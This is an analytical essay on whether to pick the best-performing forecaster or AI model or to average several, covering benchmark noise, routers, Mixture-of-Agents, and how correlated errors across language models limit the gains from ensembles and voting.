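People usually identify the better adviser from a track record, which reflects both skill and luck. Whoever comes first in a large field was probably both more skilled and luckier than average, but only the skill carries over to the next round. Sung Won Sohn's fall from first place to the lower half of a panel of about 50 economists fits this pattern. If all 50 had been equally skilled, one would still have come first, and their expected rank the next time would have been about 25th.

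When scores reflect both skill and luck, the winner should remain above average but with a smaller lead. For example, if skill and luck contribute equally to the variation in scores, the winner will keep about half of their lead over the average forecaster. Past scores are still informative, but they exaggerate differences in ability, so a decision maker who takes them at face value will too often pick one forecaster instead of averaging. Mannes and colleagues add that when a task is very easy or very hard, people perform too similarly for anyone to be meaningfully better than the rest.

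### How much of an AI model's lead is luck

The same problem affects AI models, because a test uses only a sample of the questions they might face. If a model's true accuracy is *p* and the test has *n* questions, the standard error of its score is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). At 85% accuracy on 200 questions, this is about 2.5 percentage points. The model's score would fall between roughly 80% and 90% in 95% of such tests.

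The difference between two models' scores includes the noise in both. If each model answers a different set of 200 questions, the standard error of the difference is about 3.6 points, so a lead needs to be about 7 points before it is unlikely to be due to chance.

Testing both models on the same questions usually makes the comparison more precise. Suppose they score 86% and 84% on 200 questions, a lead of four questions. Questions that both get right or both get wrong don't affect the lead. If exactly one model is right on 20 questions, the leader got 12 of those right and the other model got 8. Twenty tosses of a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about half the time. A split of 15 to 5, which is a 5-point lead, would be harder to attribute to luck. If exactly one model is right on 10% of questions, as here, a test would need about 1,000 questions before a 2-point lead was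 twice its standard error.

The more two models' errors overlap, the fewer questions it takes to tell which is better, and the less averaging them helps. Both effects favour picking the better model.

The top score in a long list of models is biased upward. Suppose 20 models all have a true accuracy of 85% and each takes a separate 200-question test. The highest score will be about 90% on average. If they all take the same test and their errors have a correlation of 0.6, their scores will tend to rise and fall together, so the top score will exceed the true accuracy by only about 3 points on average. Retesting the leading models on new questions gives scores without this bias.

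The two leading public models in late 2026 were Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Fable 5.2 scored 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI uses to combine many benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) that Astra had roughly tied it. Someone with no other information could only choose between them at random, and for numerical estimates, averaging their answers is expected to do at least as well as choosing at random.

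A general ranking also may not hold for a particular task. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (NPR, November 2026) reports on a test of seven chatbots on voting logistics, conducted for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In October, 14% of all answers were wrong or outdated, compared with one in three of Claude's and one in ten of ChatGPT's. Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit says it got comparable results on the web interface. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 only in November, so the test didn't compare the two models that tied. But a voter who chose Claude because Anthropic's models did well on general benchmarks would have had no warning of these errors.

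### The venture tournament

One forecasting tournament seems to strongly support picking the best adviser. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, a draft marked as not for citation without permission, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) asked advisers to predict which of 30 technology projects would raise the most money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. The projects had launched after the models' training data ended and were still raising money, so nobody could look up the results.

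Nineteen language models read anonymous summaries of 30 projects, each about 500 words long. Each model compared every pair of projects in both orders, making 870 comparisons, and Csaszar and colleagues ranked the projects by the number of comparisons each project won. The same set of comparisons was shared among 346 managers, while three investors with MBA training each ranked all 30 projects. Each ranking's score was its rank correlation with the money the projects raised, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is what chance would give.

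| Adviser or combination | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.74 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.71 |
| Best investor | 0.45 |
| All managers together | 0.19 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 Mini | 0.77 |
| Three best models | 0.69 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and best investor | 0.67 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro beat every ensemble of three or more advisers, including one that pooled all the models. Of the 253 possible pairs of advisers, only Gemini with GPT-5 Mini scored higher than Gemini alone, and the gain of 0.03 wasn't statistically significant. The two GPT-5 models in the trio probably added little to each other, because most versions of GPT-5 ranked the projects very similarly.

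Csaszar and colleagues conclude that picking the best model worked better than simple averaging or voting on this task. But they identified that model after seeing the results, and its lead over GPT-5 could easily have been due to chance. Earlier benchmarks would have been only a partial guide to which model would do best. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level reasoning, explained about 32% of the variation in the models' results, while MMLU-Pro, a test of broad knowledge, explained 4%. The Claude models ranked near the bottom of the AI models tested, despite being among the strongest on common benchmarks.

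In a second tournament with 26 new projects, relying on the winner of the first would have worked fairly well, although it was no longer the best model. That winner, Gemini, scored 0.63, behind a version of GPT-5 set to reason at length, which scored 0.69. GPT-5 Mini, half of the best pair in the first tournament, fell from 0.71 to 0.49. Scores were generally lower because more of the new projects raised almost nothing, which made them harder to rank. The models' standings in the two tournaments had a correlation of 0.54.

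The best adviser also depended on what the user wanted. A few projects raised most of the money, so someone investing would mainly want to find those. The managers' combined top five raised 85% as much as the five most successful projects, while the best investor's top five raised 50%. Someone who chose that investor over the managers for the better rank correlation would have made worse investments.

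The tournament is stronger evidence for excluding weak models than for relying on one winner, because its large ensembles gave poor forecasters the same weight as good ones, and 30 projects were too few to tell which of the top models was best. A select crowd, which averages only the few advisers with the best records, is harder for a single chosen adviser to beat than an average of everyone.

Csaszar and colleagues also tested whether asking a cheaper model ten times could replace asking a better model once. Pooling the ten runs improved three of the four models they tried by between 0.02 and 0.07, but Llama 3.1 8B fell from 0.46 to 0.30. None of the four matched Gemini or the best version of GPT-5. If the correlation between runs is *r*, *n* runs are equivalent to only *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent runs. At a correlation of 0.9, ten runs are equivalent to about 1.1.

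### Self-MoA: one strong model, asked repeatedly

Repeated answers from one model have worked better when another model combines them into a written response. One method of combining responses, Mixture-of-Agents, gives a summarizer the responses of several different models. *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares it with Self-MoA, in which all the responses come from the strongest model. Self-MoA therefore involves both picking a model and pooling several of its answers.

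The first comparison used AlpacaEval 2.0, which measures how often a GPT-4-based judge prefers a model's response to one from GPT-4. A summarizer that combined responses from six models won 59.1% of the time. It won 65.7% when it instead combined six responses from the strongest of those models, WizardLM-2-8x22B. On its own, WizardLM won 53.1%, and the other five models won between 25.4% and 43.9%.

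Li and colleagues identified WizardLM as the strongest model from results on the same benchmark, so they didn't test whether a user could have picked it from other evidence. But it led the next-best model by more than 9 points, and a gap that large would be more likely than a smaller one to appear again on new questions of the same kind. An earlier experiment in which a single model supplied the responses gave a different result. Li and colleagues suspect that experiment used a weaker model. If so, the advantage of Self-MoA depends on picking a strong model.

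They then tried three specialised models on general knowledge (MMLU), competition mathematics (MATH) and predicting the inputs and outputs of computer code (CRUX). They compared 13 mixtures of the three with six responses from a single model, using the same summarizer throughout.

| Task | Best of the 13 mixtures | Self-MoA | Model used for Self-MoA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 68.9% | 69.0% | best on MMLU |
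| CRUX | 47.0% | 50.8% | best on CRUX |
| MATH | 67.6% | 68.4% | best on MATH |
| All three, task not known | 60.0% | 59.7% | best on average |

On the code and mathematics tasks, a single answer from the right specialist beat every mixture. The coding model alone scored 49.5%. The mathematics model alone scored 69.6%, which was also better than Self-MoA with the general-purpose summarizer. A user who knows that a question is about mathematics, and which model is best at mathematics, has little reason to consult the others.

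The last row of the table shows results without that knowledge. When questions could come from any of the three tasks and Self-MoA had to use one model for all of them, two of the 13 mixtures beat it, by 0.17 and 0.35 points. Because these are small margins for the best two of 13 attempts, they are weak evidence that either method is better. Using the right specialist for each task would have given an average of 62.7%.

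Li and colleagues also compared two models with nearly equal MMLU scores, Llama 3.1 8B (66.4%) and Qwen2 7B (66.2%). With Qwen as the summarizer, six responses from Llama gave 71.3%, six from Qwen gave 69.0%, and three from each gave 70.7%. Using only Llama was best, but its individual lead of 0.2 points on MMLU was far too small to identify it reliably as the better choice. Choosing between the two at random would give about 70.1% on average, slightly less than the mixture.

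Across more than 70 combinations of models and settings, the final answer was better when the responses were more accurate on average and when they were more diverse. Accuracy had the larger effect on all three tasks. Adding a different model therefore helps if it is about as good as the first and can hurt if it is much worse. Adding Llama to a pool of 30 Qwen responses on MMLU raised accuracy by about 2%, but adding the coding model, which was about 5% less accurate than Qwen, lowered it by more than 1.5%.

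### Routers: picking for each question

A router is software that reads each question and sends it to the model that seems most likely to answer it well. It is meant to supply the knowledge that Self-MoA lacked in the mixed task. The manager's choice between advisers then has to be made again for every question. Routers can also save money, because asking one model costs less than asking all of them, and easy questions can go to cheap models.

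Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMRouterBench*, compared routers on a common set of models and tests. One part of the benchmark used 20 small models on 15 datasets, and *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) lists the average accuracies:

| Way of choosing a model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| At random for each question | 48.8% |
| Best single model for everything | 68.0% |
| Best router | 71.9% |
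| Best model for each dataset | 73.1% |
| A correct model for each question, whenever there is one | 91.6% |

Only the random choice and the router could be used in practice, because the other three rows rely on knowing the results. The best router beat the best single model by about 4 points, even though the single model was chosen with hindsight. But another router, RouterDC, scored only 61.3%, so a user who picked it would have done worse than with the best single model.

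Choosing the best model for each dataset would have worked slightly better than using any router. Most of the routers' gain may therefore come from recognising a question's broad subject, such as mathematics or code. In a separate comparison of 13 leading models that also took cost into account, several routers, including the commercial service OpenRouter, did not beat the best single model.

Routers do worst when most models are wrong. On about 12% of the test questions, at most three of the 20 small models were right, and the best router picked a correct model for only 24.6% of those questions.

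Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found the same limit in *The Routing Plateau* with 21 routers on five benchmarks. The five best methods on each benchmark differed by only 0.22 points on average, and even the best scored 10.6 to 29.4 points below a perfect choice. One of the simplest methods, which picks the model that did best on similar past questions, performed about as well as the more elaborate ones.

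Lu and colleagues attribute this to the fact that most routers learn which models are good in general, and few can predict when a usually weaker model will be right. Training eight routers on about ten times as many questions, and giving them larger and better-tuned components for reading those questions, raised their accuracy by only 1.24 points on average.

The gap between routers and a perfect choice partly reflects lucky answers. If 20 models guessed at random on a question with four options, at least one would almost certainly be right, but no router could predict which. Lu and colleagues tested for this on one benchmark of nine models. They asked each model every question ten times and used its majority result. The accuracy of a perfect choice fell only from 82.7% to 81.7%, so random variation between attempts explains little of the gap there. This test wouldn't rule out cases where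 a model consistently reaches the right answer by faulty reasoning.

Most of these routers choose a model before any model has answered. Lu and colleagues suggest first giving routers part of each model's attempt, which would add evidence about the current question to the models' past results. An orchestrator that reads other models' answers already has such evidence, but it has to judge them correctly.

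## How far AI models make the same mistakes

Averaging several models' answers helps only to the extent that their errors cancel, so it helps less the more often the models err in the same direction on the same questions. Most measured error correlations between different AI models fall between 0.25 and 0.8, and the correlation between repeated answers from one model is usually higher. When the correlation is in the upper part of that range, averaging helps little.

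### How correlation limits an average

Suppose the manager asks *n* models to forecast sales. Each model's errors average zero and have variance σ², and any two models' errors have correlation ρ. The error of the average forecast is the sum of the *n* errors divided by *n*. The variance of that sum consists of *n* variances of σ² and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing by *n*² gives:

expected squared error of the average = σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)/*n*

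The same quantity equals ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/*n*. Adding models shrinks only the second term, so the expected squared error never falls below ρσ². If each model typically misses by 10 units and the correlation is 0.5, the average of ten models typically misses by 7.4 and the average of a thousand by 7.1. If the errors were uncorrelated, the average of ten models would typically miss by 3.2.

The effective number of advisers is the number of independent advisers whose average would be equally accurate. Setting σ² divided by that number equal to the formula above gives:

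effective number = *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

However many advisers there are, the effective number can't exceed 1/ρ.

| Error correlation | 3 advisers | 10 advisers | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | none |
| 0.2 | 2.14 | 3.57 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.50 | 1.82 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.15 | 1.22 | 1.25 |

These formulas assume that the advisers are equally good. If they aren't, the average also has to make up for the weaker ones. Suppose the better of two models has a typical error of *a* and the weaker one has a typical error *k* times as large. The expected squared error of their average is *a*²(1 + *k*² + 2ρ*k*)/4, which is less than *a*² when *k*² + 2ρ*k* − 3 is negative. The average therefore beats the better model when:

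*k* < √(3 + ρ²) − ρ

An equal average of two models' estimates beats the more accurate model only if the other model's typical error is less than a certain multiple of the more accurate model's. That multiple is 1.73 when the errors are uncorrelated, 1.30 at a correlation of 0.5 and 1.11 at 0.8. For example, if model A typically misses by 10 units and the correlation is 0.8, averaging in model B improves on A only if B typically misses by less than 11.1. If B typically misses by 15, averaging improves on A only if the correlation is below 0.25.

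### Repeated answers compared with different models

Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, had ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, bet against one another on which of two answers to a question was true. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. The copies' errors had a correlation of 0.70, which made the ten equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. The market was right 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for a single copy. Markets with 5, 20 or 40 copies also did no better than one copy.

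The traders saw the current price before they bet, which could itself have led them to make the same mistakes. But copies of the same model that answered separately had almost the same error correlation, 0.68 on average across four small models. The correlation between different models was 0.40.

In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) found a similar difference on numerical estimates. They collected 2.5 million answers from 15 open models to 529 Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of quantities such as the number of piano tuners in a city. They measured each error in powers of ten.

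Averaging repeated answers from one model reduces their random scatter but not the error they share. Fortuna and Bertalanič found that this scatter made up about 9% of the variation in error, so averaging thirty answers from one model reduced its typical error by a median of only 1.7%. The reduction would have been 74% to 79% if each model's answers to every question had averaged out to the correct one.

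*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) is the largest recent comparison, covering 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. For one test, Chen chose six models of similar accuracy and compared their errors with the errors in repeated answers from the best one.

| Study | Correlation, one model repeated | Ten answers are worth | Correlation, different models | Ten models are worth |
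|---|---|---|---|---|
| Begin and colleagues | 0.68 | 1.4 | 0.40 | 2.2 |
| Fortuna and Bertalanič | 0.91 | 1.1 | 0.59 | 1.6 |
| Chen | 0.80 | 1.2 | 0.42 | 2.1 |

Combining different models works better than repeating one model of the same quality. In Chen's test, a mixed group was about 2.7 percentage points more accurate than the same number of answers from the best model. Fortuna and Bertalanič found that mixing five models of similar accuracy lowered the error by 6.6% compared with repeating each of them, although no mixture did better than repeating the most accurate model.

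### Models from different companies

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues measured how often each pair of AI models chose the same wrong option on questions that both got wrong. They used existing results from two public leaderboards. On Stanford's HELM, 71 models had answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. On a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, 349 models had answered 12,032 harder ones.

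| Leaderboard | Same wrong answer | Expected if wrong answers were random |
|---|---|---|
| HELM | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 42% | 13% |

Nearly every pair of models agreed more often than expected by chance. Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X v3, from the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions they both missed, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two.

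Unlike the error correlation in the formula, this measure leaves out how often two models are wrong on the same question. It matters most for votes. A vote can still produce the right answer when many models are wrong if their wrong answers differ, as they did in the competition mathematics test by Zhang and colleagues, but not if those models all give the same wrong answer.

Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and compared these ratings with their own. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the differences from the researchers' ratings had a correlation of about 0.65. Such ratings are subjective, so part of that correlation may reflect reasonable disagreement between the models and the researchers.

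*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared probability forecasts from GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 yes-or-no Metaculus questions whose outcomes became known between 2019 and 2025. Their errors (forecast minus outcome) had a correlation of 0.82 between GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 between GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 between Claude and Gemini. At the mean correlation of 0.77, the three models are equivalent to 1.18 independent ones by the formula above, although Spiro puts the figure at about 1.3.

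Because many of the questions were old, the models might have learned some of the outcomes in training. Spiro flagged 154 questions (27%) on which all three models were right and more than 95% confident. Without those questions, the mean correlation was 0.78. This check would miss outcomes that only one or two of the models had learned, but those would tend to make the models' errors less alike.

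A bigger problem is that this kind of correlation is high even for forecasters who share no evidence. Suppose an event happens half the time, and two well-calibrated forecasters each say either 70% or 30%, based on unrelated clues. Both forecasts are too low whenever the event happens and too high whenever it doesn't, so their errors have a correlation of 0.84. Averaging the two would lower their Brier score only from 0.21 to 0.19.

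Spiro's figures therefore show that a plain average of the three models would gain little, but they don't show that the models act as "a single oracle with noise". Spiro compares the figures with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, but that range comes from earlier research, not from the same questions. Aitchison and colleagues avoided the problem by comparing the forecasts themselves. On their Metaculus questions, the strongest general-purpose models gave very similar forecasts, though Grok 4's differed somewhat.

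Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven companies read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decide whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Each answer was scored as right if it matched the one that most of 100 people had given, and wrong otherwise. The models' errors had a mean correlation of 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. Rewording the instructions hardly changed the correlation, but asking the models to reason step by step raised it to 0.46.

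The majority vote of Kohli's panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best judge. On two similar sets of questions, the vote scored 6.5 and 2.5 points below the best judge. Someone choosing a single judge beforehand would not have known which one would score best.

### How often models all fail at once

A lower correlation doesn't always mean many fewer shared mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models both accept the same false claim. If they accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the rate at which both accept one is:

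*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

If two models each accept 20% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both models accept 9.8% of false claims. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%. Halving each model's error rate to 10% at the original correlation reduces it to 4.2%.

Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models, estimating each model's verdict from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families instead of the same one lowered the correlation between the two models from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. When they read the internal activity another way, the correlation also fell, but the share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

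With three or more models, even exact error rates and pairwise error correlations don't determine how often all of them fail together. Suppose three models answer four yes-or-no questions. In the first case, all three miss the first question, and just one model misses each of the other questions, a different model each time. In the second case, a different pair of models misses each of the first three questions, and all three models get the fourth right. In both cases, every model is right half the time and every pair has an error correlation of zero. But a majority vote gets three questions right in the first case and only one in the second.

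Chen found that all 67 models were wrong on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. A statistical model fitted to the correlations between each pair of models had predicted 2.3%. Because 17 is a small count, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%.

The format of the questions also affected how many mistakes the models shared. Chen gave models 79 graduate-level science questions in two forms. With multiple-choice options, there was no question that every model missed. Without them, all the models missed the same 10 questions, according to a panel of five AI graders. Lucky guesses on multiple-choice tests can therefore hide questions that no model can answer without guessing.

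A benchmark of Colombian law shows how much accuracy a vote among models can lose. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions with four options each.

| Way of answering | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Average of the 15 models | 74.6% |
| Majority vote | 84.3% |
| Best model (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 90.5% |
| At least one model right | 98.4% |

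Manrique and colleagues conclude from the last row that the group collectively "knows" the answer and that voting fails to recover it. But if 15 people guessed at random, at least one of them would be right on 98.7% of four-option questions, so the row is weak evidence of what the group "knows".

The vote was still well below the roughly 98% accuracy that fifteen models with this average accuracy would reach if their errors were independent. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, so their wrong votes rarely cancelled out. Unequal skill widened the shortfall, because the weakest model was right on only 57.7% of questions but its vote counted as much as Gemini's. Chen tested all 455 trios from a pool of 15 models, and most also lost accuracy by voting. A trio's majority vote scored on average 10 points below its best member on a hard set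 of questions and 2 points below on an easier set.

Models built by human experts have had similar limits. During the pandemic, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention combined forecasts of COVID-19 deaths from 28 models. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (Dudley and Eisenberg, 2026) compares the errors of the combined and individual forecasts with those of a simple forecast that repeats the latest observation. The combined forecast's error was 66% of the simple forecast's, compared with 67% for the best single model and 87% for the median model.

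Dudley and Eisenberg attribute averaging's small advantage over the best model to correlated errors. They found a mean error correlation of about 0.60 among models that forecast COVID-19 cases. By the formula, 28 equally good models with that correlation are equivalent to 1.63 independent ones, and averaging them would cut a relative error of 0.87 to 0.68. This is close to the actual result, although the calculation applies a correlation from case forecasts to forecasts of deaths. However, they overstate the benefit of independence. They calculate that 28 independent models with a relative error of 0.95 would reach 0.03 together, but the typical error is divided by the square root of the number of models, which gives 0.18.

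The combined forecast was still useful. Nobody knew in April 2020 which model would turn out best, and the combination did as well as the best one and much better than the median one. For influenza, a similar combination ranked second in 2021 and fifth out of 17 in 2022.

### Possible causes

Spiro suggests that different companies' models make the same mistakes because they learn from much the same public text, their developers train them to please human raters in similar ways, and they share a basic design. The study tests none of these explanations, and most other evidence comes from comparing existing models rather than from experiments.

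Kim and colleagues looked for features that predict whether two models give the same wrong answer. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, being from the same company added 6.6 percentage points to the agreement rate, and sharing a base architecture added 7.6. On HELM, being from the same company added only 2.2 points. More accurate models also agreed more on their wrong answers, even when they came from different companies. Together, the features explained 34% of the variation between pairs on Hugging Face and 61% on HELM.

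Whether two models come from the same company is a weak guide to how much their errors will differ. In Kohli's panel, the error correlation was only about 0.05 higher for pairs from the same company than for other pairs, and each of the three most correlated pairs combined models from different companies. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Theory gives a clearer reason to expect shared errors when developers adapt several models from one base model. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) shows that models built on the same base are at least as likely to be wrong together as models built on separate bases. Suppose half of all possible bases lead to a 40% error rate on some question and the other half to none. Two models whose later training is independent will both be wrong 4% of the time if they have separate bases and 8% of the time if they share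 one. Repeating only the later training generally can't remove a weakness that comes from the base.

Spiro offers some indirect evidence that models learn people's mistakes from shared text. Across five topics, the models' average bias correlated at 0.87 with that of Metaculus forecasters before ChatGPT came out, though five topics are too few to rule out chance.

Begin and colleagues ran one of the few before-and-after tests of a cause of shared errors. They compared copies of the open model Tulu 3 before and after preference training, in which developers train a model towards answers that raters prefer. The copies' error correlation rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in the smaller version and from 0.47 to 0.75 in the larger one.

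This is good evidence that preference training makes one model's answers more alike, but it doesn't explain why different companies' models make the same mistakes. A higher correlation also doesn't have to mean more shared mistakes. If training reduces the random variation in a model's answers, its remaining errors will be more correlated even if it hasn't acquired any new ones. The larger Tulu model's accuracy rose from 67.9% to 78.1% in the same step.

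In the Fermi problems, all 15 models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, pulling their answers towards roughly one or two million. This pattern explained only about 17% of the error that a model's answers to a question had in common, and different models' errors remained correlated after Fortuna and Bertalanič removed it. Removing the 5.5% of questions with suspect answers changed the models' average error by only about 5%, so mistakes in the answer key weren't the main cause either. Fortuna and Bertalanič conclude that their data can't separate the effects of shared knowledge from the effects of features of the questions.

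### Hard questions and the choice of baseline

Models can also get the same questions wrong because those questions are hard. Suppose two models each err on 5% of easy questions and 65% of hard ones, and half of the questions are hard. Even if the models' errors are unrelated within each group, those errors will have a correlation of 0.40 across all the questions, about the same as among Kohli's judges.

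Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) argue in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that judging whether models agree too much requires first deciding how much agreement to expect. The baseline used by Kim and colleagues assumes that all wrong options are equally likely to be chosen and ignores question difficulty. Jo and colleagues, one of whom also worked on the earlier study, reanalysed the two leaderboards with a method from educational testing that estimates each question's difficulty and each model's ability. The excess correlation shrank sharply on both leaderboards and became slightly negative for some pairs of models.

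However, this method infers difficulty from the models' own answers, so if every model has the same blind spot, the questions it affects will look hard. Jo and colleagues found almost no excess correlation among OpenAI's models when they analyzed them alone, but the estimated excess among those same models rose when they added other companies' models to the analysis. They also prove that for any pattern of right and wrong answers, some set of hidden question properties would make the models look independent. It is therefore impossible to tell from the answers alone how much of the agreement is due to difficulty.

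Kohli measured each question's difficulty by how much the 100 people disagreed about it, which doesn't depend on the models. A vote among independent judges with the same error rates at each of three levels of difficulty would have been about 94% accurate, compared with the actual 72%. Shared difficulty accounted for only 6.8% of that gap, or 13.5% with ten levels. But a question on which people agree can still be hard for a language model, so this doesn't rule out difficulty as the main cause.

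Kohli also simulated panels of ten people by drawing labels at random from the 100 for each question. Across the three sets of questions, these panels were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent voters, which implies error correlations of about 0.08 to 0.16, compared with 0.33 to 0.39 for the models. The comparison favours people because the same 100 people determined which answers counted as correct.

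The cause of the correlation doesn't matter to someone deciding whether to average the models they already have, because the formula depends on the total correlation. Errors due to hard questions don't cancel any better than errors due to shared training. In the Fermi experiment, repeated answers to the same question varied independently of one another, yet averaging thirty of them barely helped.

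The cause of shared mistakes matters to someone looking for a better set of models. If a question is hard for every model, replacing one with another of similar ability won't help much, but if the models share a weakness from their training, a differently trained model might not have it. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, Jo and colleagues found that models clustered more by developer and family than by overall accuracy or strengths in particular subjects. They conclude that common origins explain some of the agreement there, but they could not tell whether this was also true on HELM, where the models were less varied.

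Tieman and Markou (2026) compared 38 models in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, using a baseline that accounts for how tempting each wrong answer is. Pairs of models whose writing differed more in structure shared somewhat fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks.

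## Averaging a few good models, and learning their weights

Decision makers can use advisers' records without relying on the single best adviser. They can average the forecasts of only the few advisers with the best records, a group called a select crowd. Or they can keep more of the advisers and use past forecasts and outcomes to set each one's weight.

### How accurate select crowds are

In their 2012 draft, Mannes and colleagues compared select crowds with picking and averaging on 40 sets of laboratory estimates and on economists' forecasts of six indicators. (The finished paper covers 90 data sets.) In the laboratory studies, nearly 1,400 people made about 31,700 estimates of quantities such as temperatures, distances and prices. The researchers ranked the advisers by either their latest result or their record so far, then averaged the top two, the top three and so on up to ten.

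The table gives each method's error as a fraction of the average adviser's error on the same question. The figures for select crowds are averages over all nine sizes.

| Method | Laboratory estimates | Economists' forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging everyone | 0.63 | 0.79 |
| Picking the latest winner | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Picking the best on the longer record | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Select crowd, ranked on the latest result | 0.66 | 0.74 |
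| Select crowd, ranked on the longer record | 0.58 | 0.76 |

Select crowds were clearly more accurate than the top-ranked adviser in both kinds of data, but their advantage over averaging everyone was much smaller. Only the select crowd of economists ranked on their latest survey beat the full average by more than chance could easily explain.

The number of people needed depended on the record used to rank them. In the laboratory data, the top two people on a longer record were as accurate as the whole group, and the top seven were more accurate. When the ranking used a single answer, it took the top five to match the whole group, and no size beat it. Among economists, it took the top three to beat the full panel when they were ranked on the latest survey, and the top six when they were ranked on a longer record. These numbers come from trying nine group sizes on the same data, so they are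 only a rough guide to what would work elsewhere.

*Are Crowds Wiser Than Individuals?*, from Duke University's Fuqua School of Business, gives Soll's account of the finished paper. Averaging the forecasts of the ten economists with the best records over the previous five quarters was more accurate than averaging those of the whole panel, and adding economists beyond those ten lowered accuracy. Soll recommends the method mainly to people who could consult 30 to 100 advisers, whereas someone with four AI models has fewer weak advisers to remove.

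### When one more adviser helps

Averaging a few models is often enough because each added model reduces the error by less than the one before. In a classroom exercise that Soll describes, students guessed how many dollars' worth of nickels would fit in a water bottle. A single guess missed by $45 on average, the mean of two guesses by $35 and the mean of three by $30.

A weaker adviser can also make the average worse. Suppose a manager already averages *k* equally good models whose errors have correlation ρ, and is considering another whose typical error is *t* times theirs. If its errors have the same correlation with the others' errors, adding it at equal weight helps when:

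*t*² + 2*k*ρ*t* < (2*k* + 1)(1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)/*k*

The table gives the largest value of *t* at which the new model still helps.

| Models already averaged | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.53 | 1.13 | 1.04 |
| 10 | 1.45 | 1.05 | 1.01 |

At a correlation of 0.5, which is typical of AI models, a fourth model improves an average of three only if its typical error is less than 13% larger than theirs. For example, suppose three models typically miss by 10 units and another three by 20. If all their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average of the best three typically misses by 8.2, while the average of all six misses by 11.5, which is worse than any one of the good models alone. If the errors were unrelated, adding the weaker models would do little harm, raising the typical miss from 5.8 to 6.5.

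### Identifying a select crowd in advance

A select crowd is useful only if past accuracy predicts future accuracy. Goldstein, McAfee and Suri, in *The Wisdom of Smaller, Smarter Crowds*, tested this with fantasy soccer, a game in which people pick real footballers and score points based on how those footballers perform. About 2.5 million people played in the 2012–13 season. The number of seasons they had played before and their average rank in those seasons explained 23% of the variation in their scores.

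Goldstein and colleagues then fitted the same kind of prediction to only earlier seasons and tested it on players they had left out of the fitting. They pooled choices by counting votes, mainly on which footballer to make captain for the week, since a captain's points count double. Small groups with high predicted scores did better than the whole crowd. Many players would also have scored more by copying one person with a good record.

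Fantasy soccer differs from ordinary forecasting because players have limited budgets and a reason to choose footballers few others have chosen. The records also covered up to six seasons of 38 rounds each. Few AI models stay in use that long, although a new model can answer thousands of test questions in a day.

Advisers can be ranked by their contribution to the group as well as by their individual accuracy. *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds* (2014) measures an adviser's contribution by how much the group's accuracy changes when that adviser is left out. Among 1,233 people forecasting almost 200 current events, weights based on positive contributions worked better than equal weights or weights based on individual accuracy. A less accurate adviser can rank higher on this measure if their errors differ from everyone else's.

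### Why a weaker adviser can deserve some weight

Suppose model A has a typical error of *a*, model B has a larger typical error of *b*, and their errors have correlation *r*. If the manager gives B a weight of *w* and A the rest, the combined error is A's error plus *w* times the difference between B's error and A's. The expected squared error is lowest when:

*w* = (*a*² − *rab*) / (*a*² + *b*² − 2*rab*)

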